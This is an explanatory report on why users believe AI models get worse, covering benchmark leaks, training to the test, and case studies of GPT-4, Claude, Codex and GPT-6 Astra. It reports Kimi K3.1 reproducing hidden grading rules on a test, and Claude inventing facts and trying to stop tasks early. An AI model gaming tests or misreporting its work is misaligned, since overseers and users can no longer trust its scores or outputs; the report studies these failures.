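Some complaints that a model has been "lobotomized" are about what it is allowed to do rather than what it is able to do. One user quoted by Rahimzadeh and colleagues objected that safety updates were "blocking conversations I've had safely for months". Their category "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" includes both reduced abilities and excessive filtering, so their counts can't separate the two. Dai and colleagues found that posts about censorship or content rules already made up 5.9% of the forum in January 2023. The share was 5.4% in November 2025, with no significant trend.

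### Overfitting and "benchmaxxing"

A student who memorizes last year's exam may get a top mark on it and fail a new exam in the same subject. A machine-learning model overfits in a similar way when it fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. For a benchmark, researchers can estimate the problem by comparing two scores:

overfitting gap = score on the familiar questions − score on fresh questions of equal difficulty

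Users apply the term "overfitting" more loosely than researchers do. They say a company has overfitted or "benchmaxxed" a model when it tops benchmark rankings but disappoints them at work. This could happen in at least four ways. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, the company may have trained the model for that style of test, it may have published only the best of many results, or the test may have little to do with the user's work. In the last case, the model may not be overfitted at all.

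Leaks are the easiest of these to prove. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test questions ending up in the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for training that targets a test without including its questions. The researchers gave four public base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, some solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

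The researchers then recalculated the scores and gave no credit for any leaked question:

adjusted score = correct answers to questions that did not leak / all questions

ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% (6 of 164 problems). Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost less than two points each. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but little of the original score is good evidence of skill.

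ERNIE may be an unusual case. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models' results on original questions with their results on paraphrases of the same questions. Leaked questions generally raised scores but rarely changed which models ranked higher. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how good they all are. This supports users who say that a model isn't as good as its score, but not those who conclude that the rankings are worthless.

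Training aimed at a test is harder to prove, because it can also teach real skills. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test and changes their requirements or starting code, then compares models' scores on the two versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats this comparison and reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops fit the theory that models are trained to the test, but the altered tasks may also be harder, which would explain part of the gap.

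The evidence against Kimi K3.1 is stronger. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23% of its attempts at another test, Terminal-Bench, the model's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests and not in its instructions. This never happened with the previous version, Kimi K3. When the researchers rewrote a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule. Better programming ability alone would not explain that.

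The *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) paper describes an earlier case in which researchers wrote a new set of school math problems, GSM1k, to match the well-known GSM8k. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set. A gap of that size matters when companies advertise a lead of two or three points, but it is too small to make an excellent model useless.

A company can also improve its score by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Every measured score includes some luck, so a company that picks the highest of ten scores is partly picking the luckiest. In the researchers' simulation,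 testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a lead of that size corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64%

against the lower-rated model. Some of the advantage could be real if the versions differ in quality. But the researchers also entered several private versions on the real site, and found that a company could gain an advantage even when they were identical. Nobody has to train a model on the test for this to work, and users who expected the advertised lead would still be disappointed.

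The last possibility is that the test and the job have little in common. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model when one came out. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the share of pull requests that developers merged within a week changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. In a related comparison, the number merged per week rose by a statistically insignificant 2.4%. Hua thinks the main reason is that developers give these models tasks the older version could already do. A developer who reads about a big jump in scores and notices no difference may call the new model benchmaxxed, even though it has improved on problems this developer never gives it. As in the suspension, developers merged nearly all the pull requests even before the upgrade, so an improvement would have been hard to see.

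Users who complain of overfitting are therefore often right that benchmark scores overstate how well a model will work for them. But overfitting is a less convincing explanation when a model seems to get worse within a few days, because a model can't become overfitted without an update.

Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, and one user wrote that "coding is the only thing they didn't break". This user seemed to suspect that Google had traded other abilities for better coding scores. If so, two of the theories would have been right, because Google would have overfitted a new version and replaced the old one with it.

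### Tips, threats and other beliefs about prompts

Some users also believe they can get better answers by offering the model a tip or threatening it. The model can't receive money, but every word in a prompt affects the probabilities of the words in the answer, so offering a tip could make the answer better or worse.

Changes to a prompt that should be irrelevant can substantially affect a model's answers. *EsoLang-Bench* cites researchers who reduced models' accuracy on MMLU by up to 13% just by reordering the multiple-choice options. Someone who adds a tip to a prompt will therefore often get a different answer, and will be tempted to credit the tip when the answer is better.

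Finding out whether the tip helped would take a lot of work. If it raised a model's success rate from 80% to 84%, a user would need about 1,440 attempts with the tip and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few people would do this, and adding the tip takes only a few words. The habit does more harm if the user relies on it, because they may then take a run of failures as a sign that the company has changed the model and the tip no longer works.

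### How common are these beliefs?

Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to find the posts that mentioned particular companies or models and sort them by theme. One theme, "Performance Decline Perception", covers posts where users notice a drop in a model's quality, speed or reliability. The researchers compared how common this theme was in equal periods before and after releases, and found that it rose sharply around three releases. The changes below are in percentage points.

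| Release | Days compared on each side | Change in posts about a decline | Change in negative posts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | +9.3 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4.1 | 55 | +6.8 | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 104 | +5.6 | +0.1 |

These increases don't show that the new models were worse. The period after Claude 4.1's release included the bug that Anthropic acknowledged and the start of Anthropic's weekly limits. The long period for Gemini 2.5 included the May update and several other product changes. During that period, many people were delighted with Google's new video tools while others complained that the model had declined. The researchers split the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only against the themes found in its own batch, so they would have missed a complaint about decline in a batch where that theme hadn't come up.

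Dai and colleagues studied 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT over three years. The share expressing frustration or hatred about product updates rose from 2.4% in January 2023 to 7.8% in November 2025, though the trend wasn't statistically significant once they corrected for testing 86 topics. The rise wasn't steady, and the share reached 12.2% in the week after GPT-5 came out. Posts about a recent drop in quality made up 3.9% of the total in November 2023 and 5.0% two years later, but the fitted trend between those dates was flat. Anger about updates may have grown, but these figures are little evidence of a growing belief that ChatGPT is getting worse.

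Some users complained about quality for reasons unrelated to work. Among posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT as a companion, 6.6% also mentioned a recent decline, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of posts about using it for therapy. Some of these people thought the model was worse because it had become colder, regardless of how well it could program.

Neither study counted how many people hold each of the six theories. A complaint that ChatGPT has been slow since Tuesday can be in the same category as an accusation that OpenAI is secretly quantizing its models.

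Reddit users are also a poor sample of AI users. Dai and colleagues point out that they are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues expect Reddit's AI forums to attract technically minded early adopters. People who notice nothing wrong have little reason to post. Of the posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues classified, 38% were negative and 20% positive. Posts about Anthropic's models were negative more often in forums devoted to Claude (36.7%) than in other forums (28.7%).

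The posts on r/ChatGPT came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once, and about half of each day's posts came from people who hadn't posted there before. A small group of regulars therefore doesn't account for the subreddit's mood. A rise in complaints may come from different people posting rather than the same people changing their minds, and many of the posters may not be power users.

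The forums barely cover some companies. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found no dedicated Reddit community for Baidu, whose ERNIE model provides the clearest example of leaked test questions described here.

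## When users said a model had got worse, were they right?

In the best-documented disputes, users who said a model had got worse were usually right that something had changed, but much less often right about the cause.

The cases below are a biased sample of users' complaints. A company that finds a serious fault may publish a report, which people then quote for years, while complaints with no fault behind them usually fade without one. Suppose users make 100 complaints, 20 of them about real faults, and companies publish reports on 15 of those 20 and on two of the other 80. Someone who read all 17 reports would think users are right 88% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Faults that nobody ever finds bias the record the other way, because complaints about them look mistaken. Readers therefore can't use these cases to estimate how likely the next complaint is to be true.

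| Case | What many users suspected | Did the service get worse? | Were they right about the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI cut quality to save computing power | On some tasks, while it improved on others | No evidence for it |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Anthropic cut quality to cope with demand | Yes, for a minority of requests | No, according to Anthropic, which found three bugs |
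| Codex, autumn 2025 | Quality fell once everyone could use it | Slightly, in some sessions | Mostly not; OpenAI found several small causes |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Anthropic made the model think less because chips were scarce | Yes | Right about the thinking; the motive is in dispute |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI lowered a hidden effort setting | Nobody has published a good measurement | Reportedly yes, in temporary experiments |
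| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI sent requests to weaker models | Yes; OpenAI fixed several defects | Unproven |

### GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its release in March. One popular theory was that OpenAI had weakened it to save computing time and money, which OpenAI denied. Then researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published results that seemed to confirm the decline. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

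All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried the same question on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could really do the task, and only the guess had changed.

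The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a smaller drop than in the original version, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The two tests gave different results for the March version partly because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognize as composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 82% of the composites in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognize many of those when it worked step by step, although it once got 4,323 divided by 3 wrong. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 in March, and it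 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite.

The other tests moved in both directions:

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly counted "happy numbers" in a range, another arithmetic task | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Gave an answer to opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions it was supposed to decline | 21% | 5% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
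| Wrote correct code, once the researchers removed extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Got medical licensing questions right | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered questions that required several searches, through a software agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The code result depends heavily on what the researchers counted. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, and the website that graded them couldn't run code with those marks. ChatGPT's window uses the marks to display code in a box, so a person copying the code would have found the June version better, but a developer whose software fed the answer straight into another program would have found it broken. Format also partly explains the jump on search questions. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but didn't write it in the form the agent required.

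Narayanan and Kapoor explain such results by separating capability from behavior. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first round of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Cheaper rounds of fine-tuning then shape how the model uses those capabilities, and a new round can suppress an ability without destroying it. On this view, GPT-4 could still reason step by step in June but no longer did so when asked in the old way. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence can't prove it. To show that an ability survives, someone has to find a prompt that brings it out, and only the code test comes close to doing that here. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the ability's survival is "little comfort" to a user whose prompt has stopped working.

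GPT-4 did get worse at some things people had been using it for. OpenAI acknowledged that there might be some tasks "where the performance gets worse", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's reprint of the Scientific American article. The study didn't support the theory about saving money. Shorter answers cost less, but GPT-4's answers to the programming problems got about 20% longer, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose.

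### Claude in August and September 2025

Two years later, Claude users reported worse and less consistent answers. The suspicion that Anthropic was cutting quality to cope with demand was reasonable at the time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged that the company had capacity problems for much of July and August.

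Anthropic found three bugs in the systems that run the models. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers, affecting Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. It interfered with the step that picks the most likely next tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the results as odd characters, broken code, and weaker responses chosen more often than they should have been.

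For most of August the routing error was rare. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, put it at a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between August 5 and September 4, with the effect growing from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it hit 16% of them. If it struck at random, a developer who sent 20 requests in that hour had a 97% chance of running into it at least once:

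1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97

If the error instead repeatedly affected the same people, fewer users would have noticed it, but they would have had a bad day while their colleagues saw nothing wrong. Either way, a fault in a minority of requests can start a loud argument in which both sides report their experience accurately.

Users who doubted that the first fix had solved everything were also right, because the faults emerged one at a time. Anthropic had already reported problems that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours when it announced the bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on September 9 (Willison, 2025). It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1 then, and three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

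The decline was real, but the popular explanation, that Anthropic lowered quality to save money, was probably wrong. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, and outsiders can't verify this. But the symptoms fit bugs much better than a plan to save money, since some customers found stray characters in their code, which would not have cut Anthropic's costs.

### Codex in autumn 2025

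Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that it had been really good in preview but "almost unusable" after OpenAI rolled it out to everyone. Others said it kept hanging, and one asked whether there was an outage.

Public complaints had grown around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's own measurements showed nothing wrong, but it had a team of engineers investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's write-up, reports that they found no single large problem that could explain a steady decline.

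OpenAI's team found several small problems with Codex. They trained statistical models to predict whether people would keep using Codex from one hour to the next, based on factors such as the hardware, time of day, software version and subscription. Some older hardware looked slightly worse in these predictions and in direct tests, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

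Another finding was that people's use of Codex had changed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nearly fills the window, Codex asks the model to summarize the conversation, then starts again from the summary, a process called compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex. Someone whose project had grown over the autumn could therefore get worse results than in September from the same model with the same settings.

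The team also found that web search, changes to the prompts and two stray newline characters in each request had no measurable effect on quality. Users had complained that tasks took longer, but the delay between request and response had shortened over time. In some of the sessions they reported, the model had been retrying tasks and waiting longer each time, which they may have mistaken for a slow service.

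The inquiry's failure to find a large cause doesn't prove there was none, and it did miss at least one regression. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced a problem to a security step that ran before the program started. OpenAI had shipped that step on October 1, 2025, a month before it published the inquiry's findings. johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing the problem, and the fix is dated the next day. This regression can't explain the complaints made in September, and nobody knows how many of the later ones it explains.

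The complaints about Codex are the closest thing on record to a published false alarm. OpenAI found no sign that opening Codex to more people had caused a general decline, but some sessions were worse, for a handful of separate reasons.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work it had previously handled well, according to LeadDev, a site for engineering managers. Many thought Anthropic had run short of chips and was cutting back the model's reasoning. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, none of which changed the model's weights or the API.

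| Change | In force | Models affected | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits | Less intelligent work |
| Past reasoning deleted on every turn, because of a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
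| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy answers | Worse code |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made the new setting more prominent after users began to complain, but most people stayed on the medium default. So for a while, a typical user really was getting less thinking per request than in February.

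The bug involved the model's earlier reasoning. A language model doesn't retain a conversation between requests, so the harness resends the whole history each time, including that reasoning. Servers cache a processed copy of the history for a while, so they have less to process with each request. After a long break, the copy is gone and the servers must reprocess everything. Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour.

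Because of the bug, Claude Code dropped Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message mid-task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared. The history still showed which files Claude had changed, but not why. The change was meant to save tokens, but each deletion altered the history so that it no longer matched the cached copy, and the servers had to process more text. Anthropic thinks this is why some people ran through their usage limits unusually fast.

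Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but they were normal for some heavy users. Willison (2026) had 11 open when the report came out, and estimated that he spent more than half of his prompting time in sessions like these. Anthropic's engineers had trouble seeing the bug because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of the sessions they tested. They took more than a week to find the cause.

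The last change told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to see what each did. On one evaluation, the limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

An effect that small is hard for a person to notice. If it meant three more failures in every 100 tasks, a developer who gave Claude five tasks a day would see one extra failure about every seven days, and the limits lasted only four days. The effect may have been larger for some kinds of work. But anyone who thought Claude had become much worse that week was probably noticing something else, or was unlucky.

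Outside measurements add little evidence. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The firm tracked defects, security issues and how often Claude completed its tasks, but the article doesn't explain how it combined these into a single figure. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly the same and come from three different models, so they are a reason to worry about Claude's code in general but not evidence of a decline in March.

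### What the audit of 6,852 sessions got right and wrong

The best-known evidence from a user is an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed on GitHub. The full text is also on another GitHub user's page, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the analysis, using benvanik's own logs from January 30 to April 1, 2026. The 6,852 files cover one heavy user's work on four projects, so they can't show what happened to customers in general.

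The clearest result concerns how often Claude read files before changing them:

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A programmer who edits files without reading them will break things, so these are sensible measures. They also don't depend on anyone's memory of how good Claude used to be.

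The audit estimated the length of the model's reasoning from the signature Claude Code stores with each block of it, a string of characters whose length closely tracks that of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971 over 7,146 blocks). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month, a drop of 67%. Cherny's objection about hidden reasoning doesn't explain this drop, because all the reasoning in these logs was still visible until March 4.

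Laurenzo and benvanik were therefore right that Claude was thinking less, at least on this work. They were wrong to blame the hiding of its reasoning, which the audit describes as matching the decline "precisely". Reasoning began to disappear from the logs on March 5, one day after Anthropic lowered the default effort, and they may have blamed the hiding because it was easier to see.

The dates don't fit Anthropic's account well either. InfoQ, in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, judged that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. They do, but most of the fall in both reading and thinking came before March 4, when the first of the three changes took effect. The estimated median thinking length was already about 560 characters in the first days of March and was about 600 after March 12, so the lower default had little visible effect.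 The word limits came two weeks after the logs end, and the bug overlaps with the logs for only a week.

The switch to adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's report leaves out, is a better candidate. With adaptive thinking, the model sets how long it thinks. bcherny dates the switch to February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched. The audit's baseline for thinking ends on February 8, so the audit may compare an older model with a newer one rather than one model before and after a cut.

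Some direct evidence suggests adaptive thinking was at fault. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny confirmed that those sessions had run at high effort throughout, so the lower default wasn't to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, but it was correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One person said this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts tried it and kept getting poor results.

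Other parts of the audit are much weaker:

- **The baseline is small.** The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and about 14,900 in the bad one. Reads per edit also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first week and the second, before any of the changes under discussion, so the ratio must depend heavily on the work.
- **The work changed too.** In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In March it was five to ten or more, over ten projects, and some of the agents were starting agents of their own.
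- **One alarm had no "before".** A script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to that behavior, so its earlier silence proves nothing.
- **The cost figures don't add up.** The audit lists 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally produces at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing, and the 80-fold rise in March is largely an illusion.

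The audit also tested the theory that Claude does worse at busy hours. In the logs from after March 8, Claude did about 18% less thinking outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The audit still concluded that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load, because the median signature in the best hour was 8.8 times as long as in the worst, up from 2.6 times before March 8. But the best hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio falls back to 2.6.

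Claude ended the document with a plea to have its ability to think restored. More usefully, it also wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not."

### Was Anthropic short of chips?

Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, and that computing power was a constraint across the industry. The company had suffered outages and tightened usage caps at busy times. It had also tested removing Claude Code from the $20 plan for about 2% of new subscribers. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, but OpenAI is a competitor and so not a neutral source.

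All three changes in Anthropic's report would also have saved computing power if they had worked as planned. Lower effort uses fewer tokens, dropping old reasoning leaves less text to process, and shorter answers take less computing power to generate. Anthropic gave speed as its main reason for the first two, which a commenter quoted by InfoQ called "a convenient excuse". But saving computing power can also benefit users. Cherny explained that someone who returned to a session of 900,000 tokens after an hour could use up a significant part of their allowance with a single message, so reducing the computation would also preserve the user's allowance.

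The case against a secret cut is stronger. Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in the program itself. On April 7 it restored high effort for existing models, and it later gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default. These increases would have been hard to make if a chip shortage had forced Anthropic to reduce thinking, since most of the new capacity it mentioned to Nolan was still months away.

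The explanation that fits best is more mundane than either side's theory: Anthropic was looking for ways to make Claude Code faster and cheaper to run, underestimated how much one of them would reduce quality, and made mistakes with the others. Users were right that quality had declined and that efficiency had something to do with it. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic knew how much worse the product would get and went ahead anyway.

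Some complaints remain unresolved. According to InfoQ, Reddit users noticed that Claude Code passed parts of their work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed it. If so, these users sometimes weren't getting the model they had chosen, though this was a feature of the harness. Another user found the word limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and got better results with a script that countered them. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five problems at once, so it's hard to know which part helped.

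### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that a hidden setting called "juice", which they believed controlled how much the model thinks, had fallen from 960 to 128. Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo), who had written up the Codex inquiry, reportedly said that OpenAI had temporarily changed reasoning effort as part of experiments.

If that is right, these users had correctly identified both a change and its mechanism, which is rare. The effect on the answers is less clear. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the number translates into thinking, and a model that thinks an eighth as long doesn't make eight times as many mistakes. In an experiment of this kind, called an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. These tests tend to confuse the public argument because one developer can see a sharp decline while another, on the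 same plan and the same day, sees none.

The same month, a Codex user posted a different complaint that was easier to check. The settings that OpenAI's servers sent to the program had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Codex uses 95% of the window, so the usable amount fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400, a 27% drop. The user didn't measure the quality of the work. The cut would have made no difference in short sessions, but in longer ones a smaller window fills up sooner and forces more compaction, which OpenAI had linked to worse results in its own tests the previous autumn.

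### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Users went from praising GPT-6 Astra to complaining about it within days of its release. On September 12, 2026, Tibo, OpenAI's Codex product lead, announced that the Codex team had worked with some of the people who complained, and had confirmed and fixed several defects that affected quality, according to the Chinese financial outlet 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). So the service did have problems, and users had helped to find them.

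The complaints continued. Three days later, the Chinese technology site 快科技 described a popular theory that OpenAI was sending many people's requests to weaker models, and that Chinese-speaking users were the worst affected. The article, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), also reports that users abroad had trouble connecting, and attributes the problems mainly to a shortage of computing power. OpenAI released a new version of its app that day, which some users found helped but didn't fix the problem.

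OpenAI has acknowledged that account checks can temporarily limit access to some models, so the theory isn't absurd. But the article relies on forum posts and doesn't count the affected users or compare them with people elsewhere. People who buy access through a reseller also can't tell whether OpenAI or the reseller is responsible for any swap. OpenAI's repairs show that Astra's service had real defects, but not that anyone was secretly getting a weaker model.

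Users complained again in November about Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and this time a blogger had data. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) used a system that sets models against each other on real programming work. It found that both models used far fewer reasoning tokens than their opponents, while Astra 6 and Sol 6.1 had been about average. The blogger concluded that OpenAI had tuned the new versions to save money. That may well have been the goal, though a model that had learned to reach an answer in fewer steps would produce the same pattern. These were new models with new version numbers, so users who disliked them at least knew that something had changed.

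## Why can an unchanged model seem worse?

A model can seem to get worse even when its weights, harness and settings haven't changed. How good it looks also depends on luck, the user's work and the user's standards, and each of these can change without the company doing anything. These changes can also occur alongside a real fault, so a user who was just unlucky last week may have hit a bug this week.

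### Bad luck and good luck

Suppose that a model succeeds at 80% of tasks and that each user gives it 20. The average user sees four failures. The chance of seeing eight or more is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 3.2%

where the sum runs over *k* from 8 to 20. Among 100,000 users, that is some 3,200 people whose failure rate appears to have doubled. If a tenth of them posted about it, a forum would fill with hundreds of honest and accurate reports of a decline that never happened.

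Someone who gives the model 20 tasks every week has about an 82% chance of having at least one week like this in a year. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. A model that misunderstands an unusual database will fail at every task that involves it, so failures cluster, and bad runs are more common than they would be under that assumption.

Early good luck can also make an unchanged model seem to get worse. About 6,900 of the 100,000 users will see at most one failure in their first 20 tasks. These are the people most likely to recommend the model to colleagues or pay for a year in advance. In their next 20 tasks they will average four failures, like everyone else, and 94% of them will have more failures than they did at first. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. To these users,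 the model seems to decline after a brilliant first week, and it's natural to suppose that the company changed it.

People also share their most impressive results when a model comes out. A user whose own early results were average may still compare the model's later output with other people's best examples.

### Harder tasks and messier projects

A user who gets good results will usually try something harder. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, people who have used Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes newcomers as more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or party food ideas. In an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer.

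Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. A new user gives it nine short tasks for every long one, and it fails 13% of the time. Six months later, half of this user's tasks are long, and it fails 25% of the time. The failure rate has nearly doubled, though the model is as good at each kind of task as before.

Programmers seem to be handing over longer jobs. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, to more than 45 minutes. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic's other explanations are that experienced users came to trust the program with more ambitious tasks and that the program itself kept improving.

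Experience also makes people better at using a model, which can make an unchanged model seem better. Anthropic found that experienced users' success rate was about 4 percentage points higher than newcomers' on the same kind of task, after controlling for the choice of model, the use and the country. If the imaginary user above gained 4 points on both kinds of task, their failure rate after six months would be 21% instead of 25%, still well above the original 13%. The 4-point difference may overstate the benefit of experience, because people who get poor results tend to give up and so never become experienced users. It also depends on Claude's judgment, from the transcripts, of whether each conversation succeeded.

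Users can remember choosing more ambitious work, but a project can also get harder without any such choice. In the first week, "add a search box" might mean changing two files in a small program. Six months later, the same request may involve the login system, a database and several hundred lines of code that nobody has looked at since the model wrote them. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete a 10-step job without a mistake 82% of the time, but a 50-step job only 36% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the drop is usually less steep. Still, the user typed the same request and got a worse result, which feels like good evidence that the model changed. Long sessions make this worse. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, it linked repeated summarizing of the conversation to poorer work.

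### Habituation

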